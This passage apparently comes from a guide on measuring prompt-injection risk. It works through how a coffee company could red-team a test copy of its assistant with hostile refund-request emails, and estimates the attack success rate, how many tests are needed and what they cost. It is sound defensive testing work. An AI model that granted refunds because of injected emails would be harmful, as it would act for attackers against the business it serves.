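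The coffee company can estimate its risk from prompt injection by attacking a test copy of its assistant. Suppose it sends 200 different hostile emails asking for a refund and none succeeds. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, if ten real attackers a year each sent one email, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14 percent, well above the 3 percent in the table.

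To support the 3 percent figure, the company would need about 1,000 failed attempts, which would put the success rate below 0.3 percent. The inference would cost about $40 at four cents a message. Writing 1,000 emails that really differ takes longer, although a model can draft them, and a determined attacker may still try something they don't cover. The result applies only to the assistant as tested, so the company has to repeat the test when it changes the model or adds a tool.
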